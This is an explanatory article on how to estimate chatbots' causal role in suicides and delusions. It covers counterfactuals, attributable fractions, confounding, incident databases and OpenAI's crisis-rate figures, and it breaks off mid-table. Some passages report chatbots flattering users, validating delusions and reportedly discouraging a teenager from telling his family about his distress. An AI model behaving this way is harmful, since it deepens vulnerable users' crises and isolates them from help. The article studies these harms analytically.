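# Estimating how much chatbots contribute to real-world harm

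## What it means for a chatbot to have caused harm

Chatbots such as ChatGPT use a large language model to converse with people. ChatGPT alone has about 900 million weekly users, according to *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), a study of harm reports. Some users have died by suicide or become delusional after long exchanges with a chatbot, and relatives, doctors and lawyers have attributed these outcomes to the chatbot. Whether they are right depends on what would have happened otherwise. A chatbot's marginal contribution is the difference between the harm that occurred and the harm that would have occurred under a stated alternative, such as no chatbot or a safer one.

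In one composite case, a 24-year-old with two earlier episodes of depression starts using a chatbot for coursework and within weeks is talking to it most nights about loneliness. Some replies suggest calling a friend or a crisis line. Others show sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user, by agreeing with the user's bleakest statements. Over the same months, the user loses a job and stops seeing a therapist. In the seventh month, the user dies by suicide.

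People who argue about such a death are often asking different things:

- Can conversations with a chatbot lead to suicide in anyone at all?
- Did these conversations lead to this death?
- Among all users, how many more people die, or fewer, because the chatbot exists?
- Would a differently designed chatbot have led to a different outcome?
- Could the company have foreseen the death, and does it deserve blame?
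- Should another person with a history of depression use the chatbot?

### Two outcomes, one of them unseen

Statisticians define a causal effect as a difference between potential outcomes. Let Y(1) be a person's outcome over some period if they use the chatbot, and Y(0) the same person's outcome over the same period if they don't, where 1 means death and 0 means survival. The chatbot caused the person's death if Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0, and prevented it if Y(1) = 0 and Y(0) = 1.

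In the composite case, everyone knows that Y(1) = 1, but nobody can observe the counterfactual, Y(0), because the person did use the chatbot. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) stresses that nobody could ever observe both values for one person. A chat log or an interview with the family may make it more or less believable that the person would have survived without the chatbot, but neither measures Y(0).

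The comparison holds fixed everything that happened before the exposure, so the user's earlier depression is present both with and without the chatbot. Later events may differ. The loss of therapy is part of the chatbot's effect if the user gave it up because the chatbot seemed a good enough substitute, but not if the therapist retired.

A death can also have several causes in this sense. Dawid and his co-authors imagine Ted, who smoked for 20 years, lived beside a busy road and developed lung cancer. Smoking and air pollution may each have been necessary for the cancer, so the probabilities that each one caused it can add up to more than 1. Similarly, proof that the job loss contributed to the composite death would not clear the chatbot. People seem to judge causation differently. In the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026),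 which measured judgments of causality separately from those of blame, foreseeability and the counterfactual, participants tended to give the AI's developer a strong causal role. This lowered the role they gave the human user, as if there were a fixed amount of causation to share out. Clinicians do sometimes describe several causes. In the case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, they judged that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors in the patient's deterioration, but not the primary cause of the psychosis.

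### The choice of comparator

"Without the chatbot" doesn't fully describe the alternative. Dawid and colleagues illustrate this with Ann, who takes two aspirins for a headache. If she hadn't, she might have taken none, or three, or gone to bed with a wet towel around her head. The causal question is precise only once someone specifies the comparator, or "counterfactual foil". Similarly, the person in the composite case might have spent those nights talking to a sister, searching the web, using a rival chatbot or lying awake.

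Different fields make different comparisons. Epidemiologists usually compare users with non-users. In product liability law, a claim of defective design commonly rests on a safer design the maker could have adopted, so the comparison is between the chatbot as sold and a modified one. Security researchers who study whether chatbots help people carry out attacks compare a person who has a chatbot with a person who has only the internet, and call the gain in ability "uplift".

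Whether a chatbot caused harm can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose that 110 of a million users die in a year, that 120 would have died with no chatbot, and that 90 would have died with a safer model. The product then prevented a net 10 deaths compared with no chatbot, but caused a net 20 compared with the safer model. A company and a plaintiff could therefore cite opposite results, and both would be accurate.

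A comparison with "no use" must specify what would end the use. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, discussed conflicting estimates of the deaths attributable to obesity and argued that better statistics alone could not settle what the numbers meant, because researchers also had to say which intervention would remove the risk. Who stopped using chatbots, and what they did with the time instead, would differ between a ban, an age limit and a user's own decision to quit.

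The exposure is just as ambiguous. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) separates the effect of being assigned to a chatbot from the effects of the system's general way of responding, a single message, a whole conversation, a feature such as incivility, and the accumulated dose of that feature. The exposure is hard to define partly because users help write the conversation. Fresh and Shin imagine an experiment that randomly assigns a therapist and an internet troll to the same rude chatbot. The therapist calms the exchange and the troll inflames it, so the same assignment leads to very different conversations. In the composite case, the bleakest replies answered the bleakest messages, so a comparison between people who did and did not receive such replies would partly reflect which of them were already in despair.

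When there are more than two alternatives and the outcome has degrees, as distress does, counting how many people do better or worse under each alternative can rank the alternatives in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, construct a tuberculosis example with six outcomes ranked from death to full cure. At least half the patients do better on strong antibiotics than untreated, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do better untreated than on weak antibiotics. The average outcome is the same in all three cases. In the same way, a developer that compared each new model only with the previous one, counting users made better and worse off, could pass every test and finish with a model that left most users worse off than the original. Sawant and Stensrud favor comparing average outcomes, which cannot produce a circle.

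### Populations and single cases

Suppose a large trial finds that 30 percent of people with headaches recover after aspirin and 12 percent recover without it. If Ann resembles the people in the trial, those two figures are all she needs to decide whether to take one. But if she takes it and recovers, neither this trial nor a larger one of the same kind can show whether the aspirin was the reason, because she might have been among the 12 percent who would have recovered anyway.

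Statisticians call the decision a problem about the effects of causes, and the later question a problem about the causes of effects. John Stuart Mill drew this distinction in 1843, writing that the effects of causes are "far more accessible to our study than the causes ..." (quoted in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, 2013).

Courts draw a related distinction between general causation, whether an exposure can cause a kind of harm, and specific causation, whether it caused this person's harm. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) illustrates the distinction with a US lawsuit in which more than 3,000 women claimed that Pfizer's cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The court found that the plaintiffs had not established general causation for doses of 10, 20 and 40 milligrams, though it was open to considering the question for 80 milligrams.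 It found no proof of specific causation in the two individual cases it examined more closely, and Pfizer won. The family in the composite case would have to prove both kinds of causation. A regulator deciding whether to require a design change could act on evidence of general causation and an estimate of the effect's size.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose that 150 of a million chatbot users die by suicide in one year, compared with 120 of a million non-users who are similar in every relevant way. The base rate, which is how often the harm occurs without the chatbot, is then 120 per million per year.

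The relative risk (RR) is the rate among users divided by the rate among comparable non-users:

RR = 150 / 120 = 1.25

The excess is 150 − 120 = 30 deaths. The attributable fraction is the share of deaths among users that this excess represents:

(RR − 1) / RR = 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.20, or 20 percent

The share is smaller for both groups together, at 30 of 270 deaths, or about 11 percent. *Effect Modification and Its Impact on Preventable and Attributable Fractions* treats this total-population share as the measure relevant to policy.

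Even in a study of two million people, chance would remain a serious alternative explanation. The 95 percent confidence interval for the relative risk, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, would run from 0.98 to 1.59. That range narrowly includes 1, which means no effect.

Even if the excess is real, we can conclude that the chatbot caused 30 deaths only if it prevented none. The table shows two ways of dividing the million users that produce the same data.

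| What would happen to the user | If the chatbot prevents no deaths | If it prevents 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Dies with or without the chatbot | 120 | 100 |
| Dies only with the chatbot | 30 | 50 |
| Dies only without the chatbot | 0 | 20 |
| Survives either way | 999,850 | 999,830 |
| Deaths observed among users | 150 | 150 |
| Deaths expected without the chatbot | 120 | 120 |

In the right-hand column, the chatbot caused 50 deaths and prevented 20. The net effect is still 30 deaths, but the gross harm is two thirds larger than in the left-hand column, and the chatbot caused a third of the deaths among users instead of a fifth. Even a perfectly run randomized trial could not distinguish the two columns, because it would record only the totals of 150 and 120 deaths. Similarly, an average effect of zero could mean that the chatbot caused some deaths and prevented an equal number.

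*Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter written for US judges, describes the attributable fraction as the maximum proportion of disease that can be attributed to an exposure. This is correct for what a ban could achieve, since removing the chatbot from everyone would save 30 lives on balance, but the chatbot may have caused more than 30 deaths. The 20 percent figure is therefore only a lower bound on the probability that the chatbot caused any one death. The chapter also cautions that "attributable" does not necessarily mean "caused by", and that drawing a conclusion about an individual plaintiff from group data is beyond the limits of epidemiology. Some courts look for a doubling of risk, and a relative risk of 1.25 falls short of that.

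The usual formulas also miss cases that an exposure merely brings forward, as Sander Greenland and James Robins showed in 1988 and *Causal models in epidemiology* recounts. If a person who would have died in November dies in March because of the chatbot, that person counts among the year's deaths with or without the chatbot and adds nothing to the excess. The usual fraction therefore generally understates the share of cases in which the exposure played a causal part, and we cannot tell from the data by how much.

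### Confounding, reverse causation and ascertainment

The example assumed that non-users were comparable to users, but comparable non-users are hard to find in practice. The National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025), in the current edition of the judges' manual, explains that most epidemiology is observational because researchers cannot ethically expose people to a suspected harm to study it. The people in these studies choose their own exposure.

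Confounding occurs when a third factor influences both chatbot use and harm. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed 952 Americans aged 18 to 25 and screened them for early signs of psychosis. Those at elevated risk were no more likely than the rest to have ever used a chatbot. But among users, 22 percent of the elevated-risk group used one several times a day, compared with 10 percent of the low-risk group. If the vulnerability came before the heavy use, heavy users would have more psychotic episodes than light users even if chatbots had no effect.

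A modest difference between users and non-users can make chatbots appear to cause deaths when they don't. Suppose that people who have had depression die by suicide at a rate of 600 per million a year and everyone else at 60, and that chatbots change neither rate. If one in six users has had depression, 150 per million users will die by suicide each year. If one in nine non-users has, their rate will be 120. The whole excess in the worked example would then be due to depression being more common among users.

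In reverse causation, the harm or its early stage leads to the chatbot use. For *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 people and found at least moderate depressive symptoms in 32 percent of daily AI users and 26 percent of others. After the researchers adjusted for age, income and similar traits, daily users had about 30 percent higher odds of such symptoms. The survey covered a single point in time, and the researchers wrote that their results were "equally consistent" with depression leading people to use AI more. They also could not rule out confounding by earlier psychiatric diagnoses.

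Following people over time helps show whether chatbot use leads to symptoms or symptoms lead to chatbot use. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a study by Huang and colleagues of 3,843 adolescents at two time points, in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the reverse. This is evidence for reverse causation in that group, though it concerns common symptoms, not rare crises. Causation may also run both ways in the same person. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* raises the possibility that people with emerging psychosis or loneliness seek out AI companionship, which then shapes their symptoms.

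Randomization does not remove the problem if participants decide how much to use the chatbot they receive. *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, a critique of an MIT and OpenAI trial, gives the hypothetical example of Jonny, whose loneliness score falls from 32, the maximum, to 22. Jonny has improved, yet is probably still lonelier than most other participants. If the loneliest people also talk to the chatbot most, heavy use and high final loneliness will go together even when the chatbot is helping. The trial's analysis adjusted for starting scores, which accounts for most of this pattern, but the critics argue that it may not account for all of it.

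Ascertainment is how cases are noticed and recorded. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* analyzed 185 accounts from self-selected participants who believed that a chatbot had contributed to a mental health harm. The researchers said the study could not estimate how common such harm is or what part the chatbot played. In the worked example, a register of every user who died would list 150 people, at least 100 of whom would have died anyway in either version of the table. It would omit the 20 people the chatbot may have saved, because a prevented suicide produces no report. The number of reports can also change when the number of deaths does not. For example, more relatives may search a phone for chatbot conversations after a widely covered lawsuit.

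## News reports and incident databases

Much of the public evidence that chatbots harm people comes from news stories, often about lawsuits. Two databases sort these stories into "incidents", which researchers use as data, but the databases can treat the same death very differently.

### How a story becomes an incident

The AI Incident Database is a public archive with human editors. Anyone can submit an item and is encouraged to do so when in doubt. By 2024 the database held over 750 incidents drawn from more than 3,000 reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024).

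*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) distinguishes reports from incidents. A report is a source document, such as a news article or court filing, and an incident is the editors' own account of one event. To open an incident, an editor needs at least one source with evidence of a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a harm or near harm, and a causal role for the system. Editors add later articles and lawsuits about the same event to the existing record. They classify studies that describe a pattern without identifiable events separately, as "issues".

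To decide whether an AI system played a causal role, editors ask whether the harm would probably have occurred "in substantially the same way" without it. This counterfactual test is lenient, because a chatbot that changed how or when a person died could count as playing a causal role even if the person would have died that year anyway. The editors rely on public sources and do not try to settle disputed facts, so they often use "reportedly" and "allegedly" in their titles.

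The database counts a near harm only if something outside the system averted it. A built-in safeguard that worked as designed usually doesn't qualify, so the database has no category for suicides that a chatbot helped to prevent.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, automates these decisions in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives the steps:

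1. Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into "events". About 1,000 events a day have AI-related tags.
2. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, filters out events that seem irrelevant. The larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, where AI directly or indirectly led to harm, hazards, where it plausibly could, and unrelated events.
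3. The models classify each article in the same way, and the event takes the most common label among its articles.
4. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, compares the new event with the ten most similar existing entries and decides whether any of them belong together.

The OECD does not verify the articles. It adds articles to an event for only four days and warns that later ones are likely to appear as a separate event, so a death that stays in the news can be counted as several incidents.

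This happened with Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 and whose parents sued OpenAI. The human editors have one record of his death, the AI Incident Database's *16-Year-Old Allegedly Received Suicide Method Guidance from ChatGPT Before Death* (2025). It has eight reports attached, two of which are the same BBC story at different web addresses. The OECD's monitor has at least three entries:

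- the OECD's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025), from August 2025, when the parents sued;
- the OECD's *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025), from November 2025, when OpenAI replied in court;
- the OECD's *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026), from April 2026, when his mother was campaigning for new laws.

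Two more entries appear to cover the same seven lawsuits against OpenAI: the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT-Linked Suicides and Psychological Harm* (2025) and, five days later, its *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT's Role in Suicides and Mental Health Crises* (2025).

### Causal wording and the evidence behind it

The November 2025 entry on Raine's death opens with a careful summary of his parents' allegations and OpenAI's denial of responsibility. Below it, a machine-written explanation of the label "incident" includes the claim that "the AI system's use directly led to injury or harm to a person". The evidence attached to the entry is press coverage of a contested lawsuit, much of it about OpenAI's denial.

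GPT-4o did not classify that coverage consistently. It judged that one Japanese article about the denial "does not establish that the AI system directly or indirectly caused the harm". It labeled most of the other articles as incidents, though they reported the same court filing, and the entry took the majority label. Four regional Japanese newspapers ran nearly the same headline, and each counted as a separate vote. The OECD entry also includes an article about holiday advertising. An incident in this monitor is best read as "news outlets reported an allegation of harm", regardless of the explanation given below it.

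An incident does not always correspond to an event, either. The OECD logged a study of 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients' records as one incident, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*, and described the AI's role as "pivotal". Under the AI Incident Database's rules, a study like this would normally be classed as an "issue" rather than an incident. Another OECD entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Suicides and Mental Health Harms Among U.S. Youth*, combines opinion pieces with a story about OpenAI's own estimate of how many users show signs of crisis. The model classified that estimate as evidence of a causal link, although a count of users in crisis does not show what caused the crises.

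### What the news stories contain

Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, searched Google News in English and French, screened 214 articles, and kept 71 that described a specific psychiatric crisis and linked it in time to generative AI use. These articles covered 36 cases. The search went back to November 2022, but all 71 articles appeared between September 2025 and January 2026, and 48 came from US outlets.

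Most of the review's figures count articles, not people. For many questions, the researchers had usable codes for 61 articles. Of these, 35 reported a suicide and 12 a psychiatric hospitalization. The 35 articles may describe far fewer than 35 deaths, because a widely covered death counts once for every article about it. The review's abstract calls the 61 articles cases, although there were only 36 cases. Of the 21 articles about minors, 19 involved a death, compared with 17 of the 35 about adults. This difference reflects which stories newspapers run and is not evidence that chatbots are more dangerous to minors.

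Of the 61 articles, 45 gave the AI system's behavior as the main explanation for the harm. Only 1 drew mainly on police or medical documents. The table shows what evidence the articles used and how they described the chatbot's causal role.

| Main evidence in the article | "Alleged" | "Contributed to" | "Caused" | Other or unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs or screenshots | 23 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 34 |
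| Family testimony | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Lawsuit or complaint | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Multiple sources | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Police or medical report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Other or unknown | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 33 | 14 | 5 | 9 | 61 |

Journalists were fairly careful about claiming causation. More than half of the 71 articles used "alleged", and only five used "caused". Their omissions are a more serious problem. Only four articles mentioned an alternative explanation, and 38 gave no information about the person's psychiatric history. A chat log is good evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but it may not show an earlier illness or a lost job. Journalists can rarely get medical records, so the lack of them doesn't make the stories false.

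Lawsuits also influence which cases become news. Chung and colleagues could code legal action for 45 articles, and 42 of those mentioned a lawsuit. Chung and colleagues suggest that litigation gives journalists a ready narrative and documents to quote, and that it favors fatal cases. A legal complaint also presents only the plaintiff's account and is written to win the case.

### Accounts submitted by users and families

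*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* covers 185 accounts that the Human Line Project, a support group, collected through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. The form received 137 first-hand and 100 second-hand responses. After removing duplicates and unusable answers, the researchers had 95 accounts from users and 90 from relatives, partners and others. They could not verify any diagnosis. The support group's chief executive co-wrote the paper, and two other co-authors have OpenAI funding for unrelated research.

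Clinicians working in pairs judged that 102 of the accounts, or 55 percent, described delusions. The two raters agreed on 71 percent of accounts, with a kappa score of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Short accounts often did not show how firmly the person held a belief.

Self-selection could bias the 55 percent figure in either direction. People having a delusion may not recognize it, and so not fill in the form. Relatives may report mainly the most conspicuous cases. The raters found delusions in 48 percent of first-hand accounts and 62 percent of second-hand ones, which fits both explanations. People with milder problems, such as lost sleep, may never look for a support group.

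The figure for earlier illness is also flawed. Overall, 32 percent of the accounts mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but the form for second-hand accounts never asked about one. Among first-hand accounts, the share was 55 percent. That share could be too high if people with a diagnosis are quicker to recognize and report symptoms, or too low if they tend to blame their illness rather than the chatbot. To learn whether earlier illness makes harm more likely, researchers would need to know how common it is among similar users who were not harmed.

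In most of the 86 accounts that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. The researchers note that ChatGPT gained memory across conversations in April, the same month OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. They add that the cluster may only reflect growing use. People may also be more likely to report recent events, which would produce a similar cluster because the form opened in August 2025.

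### Why these counts cannot give a rate

A rate needs a count of harms and a count of the people exposed, known as the denominator. Aviation has both. According to the AI Incident Database, deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. The number of chatbot incidents, by contrast, depends on three quantities:

reports = number of users × rate of harm × chance that a harm is reported

The number of reports could double because the number of users, the rate of harm, or the chance that a harm is reported has doubled. Dividing the reports by ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would not give the rate of harm, because nobody knows what share of harms is reported. As one of the media review's authors wrote in Stuff, there is no reliable estimate of how often such harms occur or whether they are increasing.

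The chance of a report also varies greatly between kinds of harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognize it as an AI failure, a record has to survive, the record has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's scope. Because a harm must pass all six, small differences at each filter can lead to large differences in how often it is recorded. In an invented example, a kind of harm with a 90 percent chance at each filter would enter the database 53 percent of the time, and one with a 50 percent chance would enter it less than 2 percent of the time.

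News reports and incident databases are likely to record a death followed by a lawsuit and published transcripts, but not months of growing dependence on a chatbot. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyzed 1,331 child-related incidents from three databases and concluded that slow harms of this kind are probably undercounted because they rarely produce a single reportable event. None of the incidents included a child's own account.

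The chance that an incident is reported also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, points out that public attention to AI tends to grow with its use, so the number of reports can rise even if the rate of harm does not. Later, as AI becomes routine, each incident may attract less coverage. The proposal suggests that the second effect is probably much larger.

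### Signals from drug-safety reports

Drug regulators have long worked with reports that have the same weaknesses. The FDA, the US drug regulator, accepts reports of side effects without proof that the drug was responsible. It warns that publicity affects reporting, that some reports are duplicates, and that the data cannot be used to calculate how often a side effect occurs. Regulators still find the reports useful for detecting signals. The European Medicines Agency's *Signal management* defines a signal as information about an adverse event that a medicine may have caused and that needs further investigation.

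To find signals without a denominator, analysts compare reports with other reports. As *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* explains, they look for combinations of drug and event that are more frequent than the rest of the database would lead them to expect. The EMA has used the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) for this:

PRR = share of the product's reports that mention the harm / share of other products' reports that mention it

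Suppose a register of software complaints has 200 reports about one chatbot, 40 of which mention delusions, and 9,800 reports about other products, 196 of which mention delusions. The shares mentioning delusions are 20 percent and 2 percent, so the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 10. The PRR can change even when the amount of harm doesn't, so this result does not mean that the chatbot makes delusions ten times as likely. If a famous lawsuit prompted 40 more people to report delusions, the PRR would rise to about 17. If the company instead fixed its billing system and 100 billing complaints disappeared, the PRR would double to 20.

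The media review's figures show how comparing products by their news coverage can mislead. Among articles with a coded severity, 8 of 10 about Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters, involved a death, compared with 31 of 49 about ChatGPT. But all ten Character.AI articles were about minors, and articles about minors nearly always involved a death. The review's tables imply that ChatGPT had the higher share among articles about minors, with 11 of 11 involving a death. With so few articles, and several often about the same death, neither comparison provides much evidence about the products.

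Signals can still save time. In an EMA study reported by PharmTech, statistical screening of reports detected drug-safety problems "significantly earlier" than routine monitoring. But some signals are false alarms. According to IntuitionLabs' *FAERS 2026* (2026), a 2023 concern about suicidal thoughts in people taking GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, was dropped after an analysis of 91 trials with about 108,000 participants.

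### New harms and possible mechanisms

Reports are most useful for revealing a kind of harm that nobody was looking for, because a family can describe anything that happened, while a trial or survey measures only the outcomes its designers thought to include. The article in Stuff gives the example of thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects. Doctors reported the first cases before epidemiological studies confirmed the link.

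Detailed reports also suggest how a chatbot might do harm. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* reports that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of the 102 accounts with delusions, and that only 3 of all 185 accounts described a chatbot challenging them. In the Raine case, according to the AI Incident Database, transcripts reportedly show ChatGPT offering empathy but at times discouraging Raine from telling his family. Researchers can look for these behaviors, agreeing with delusions and encouraging secrecy, in complete chat logs, and developers can try to change them.

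To investigate what caused an incident, researchers need details such as the system's outputs and the sequence of events, which public databases seldom have. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes that these databases mostly hold high-level information, which helps researchers classify incidents and spot trends. European rules are beginning to require some developers to report the fuller details after serious incidents.

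## OpenAI's weekly counts of users in crisis

A company that runs a chatbot knows how many people use it and can search their conversations, so it can calculate rates that news reports cannot supply. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that in a given week, 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's active users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07 percent showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, so the percentages correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The figures do not show what led people to write these messages.

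### How OpenAI classified conversations

OpenAI wrote guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe the signs of a sensitive conversation and good and bad replies. Mental health experts reviewed the definitions. The 0.15 percent of users covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The separate figure of 0.05 percent of messages also includes implicit signs. OpenAI also put 0.15 percent of users in a category for unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The categories overlap, so adding the percentages would count some people more than once.

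A system that looks for rare crises among users has to balance missing real cases against flagging people who are not in crisis. OpenAI acknowledged that it accepts some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and compared this to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

As a hypothetical example, if 0.10 percent of users express suicidal intent, a detector that finds 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.07 percent of everyone else would flag 0.15 percent of users, and nearly half of those flags would be false. If the true share is 0.30 percent, a detector that raises no false alarms but misses half the cases would also flag 0.15 percent. The same published figure could therefore represent 800,000 people or 2.4 million. OpenAI did not give its error rates in the announcement, though it warned that its estimates "may change materially"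 as its methods improved.

The result also depends on what the classifier is set up to flag. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has a classifier that flags fictional scenarios about suicide as well as possible suicidal thoughts, according to its *Protecting well-being of users*. A count based on that classifier would include some people who were writing fiction. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model required to name a problem in every conversation will find one, however small, and so will overstate how often things go wrong.

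OpenAI's figures also lack a baseline. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators at first looked for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and that the company was not yet searching conversations for self-harm or distress. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether 0.15 percent was an increase or a decrease.

In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million but gave no new crisis figures. In August, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) multiplied that number by the old 0.15 percent and got 1.35 million people a week. This calculation assumes that the share stayed the same for ten months while OpenAI changed its models and safeguards. Anthropic described its crisis classifier but did not say what share of users it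 flags.

### Fewer bad replies

OpenAI published its estimates along with evidence that a new version of its GPT-5 model replied better. The table combines the two.

| | Suicide and self-harm | Psychosis, mania and similar | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.15% | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Fall in substandard replies in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
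| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 52% | 39% | 42% |
| Score on automated tests, previous GPT-5 to new GPT-5 | 77% to 91% | 27% to 92% | 50% to 97% |

The size of the improvement depends on the test and on which older model the new one is compared with. For psychosis and mania, the automated test results imply that bad replies fell by 89 percent, from 73 in every 100 to 8. In real use, the estimated fall was 65 percent. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found a fall of 39 percent. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were hard, and cautioned that error rates on them do not represent ordinary use. The clinicians agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time about whether a reply was desirable.

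OpenAI reported the figures for real use as relative changes, without giving the underlying rates. A 65 percent fall could mean that bad replies went from 20 in every 100 to 7, or from 1 in every 100 to about 1 in 300.

Even with the absolute numbers, we could not estimate the total harm without knowing how much harm a bad reply does. If most of the danger comes from a small number of terrible replies late in very long conversations, improving thousands of mildly inadequate replies could prevent almost no deaths. The same improvement could save many lives if ordinary bad replies often stop people from seeking help. A user who gets a safer reply may also turn to a different chatbot.

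A reply that meets the company's standard could do harm. Miers and Yeh argue in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* that directing people to a crisis line at the first mention of distress can cause shame and deepen hopelessness, as can ending the conversation. They don't estimate how often this happens, but their objection applies to any score that counts a referral as a success without checking what the person did next.

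More recent company tests also did not follow real users to see what happened to them. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported a 50 percent improvement in safe replies in long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86 percent of longer test conversations on these subjects, compared with 56 percent for Opus 4.1. These results are good evidence that the models' behavior changed as the companies intended.

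Companies' measures of benefit have this weakness too. Anthropic studied conversations in which people sought advice or companionship and found that users typically sounded more positive as the conversation went on. A person might sound happier because the chatbot helped or because it agreed with them, and in either case might feel worse the next day.

### Altman's 1,500 deaths a week

In a September 2025 interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, estimated that about 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT and still die by suicide. According to The Singju Post's *Transcript* (2025), he reasoned that 15,000 people die by suicide each week and that about 10 percent of the world talks to ChatGPT. "They probably talked about it," Altman said, adding, "We probably didn't save their lives."

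The 1,500 is an estimate of how many ChatGPT users die by suicide each week. It includes users who never mentioned despair to ChatGPT, such as someone who only asked for recipes. Altman guessed that they probably talked about it, and some news outlets merged his guess with the estimate. For example, ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned* reported that as many as 1,500 people a week may be discussing suicide with ChatGPT before they die.

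The estimate also can't show whether ChatGPT affects suicide. Altman took 10 percent of all suicides, which assumes that users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else. His answer would have been 1,500 even if ChatGPT had doubled or halved its users' risk.

We can make that assumption explicit by starting from the base rate. The World Health Organization counts about 720,000 suicides a year, as Storyboard18's *Sam Altman admits having sleepless nights since ChatGPT launch* notes, which is roughly 9 for every 100,000 people. If ChatGPT has no effect and its users resemble the world's population, the expected number of deaths among 800 million users is:

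800,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 72,000 a year, or about 1,400 a week

If ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' risk by 1 percent, there would be about 14 more or fewer deaths a week, or about 720 a year. With 900 million users, the expected number of deaths is about 1,560 a week, so a 1 percent change would be about 16.

An effect of this size would matter a lot, but it would be very hard to detect. Chance typically moves a weekly count of 1,400 up or down by about 37. Chance matters less over a full year, when it would typically move a count of 72,000 by only about 270. The larger problem is that the expected number is uncertain by more than 1 percent. Dividing 720,000 deaths by a world population of 8.2 billion gives a rate of 8.8 per 100,000. Using 8.8 instead of 9 lowers the expected count by about 30 deaths a week, which is twice the effect we are looking for.

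### How age and country change the expected number

ChatGPT's users are not representative of the world population. For example, few of them are small children, who almost never die by suicide. If a fifth of the world's people are too young to use ChatGPT and none of them die by suicide, the rate among everyone else is 9 / 0.8, or about 11 per 100,000. The expected number of suicides among 900 million users then rises from 1,560 a week to about 1,950, solely because of users' ages.

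Suicide rates also vary with age and country. The next table uses invented rates and two invented ways of dividing 900 million users.

| Group | Suicides per 100,000 a year | Users in mix A | Users in mix B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25, low-rate country | 4 | 350 million | 100 million |
| Under 25, high-rate country | 10 | 100 million | 200 million |
| 25 or older, low-rate country | 8 | 350 million | 200 million |
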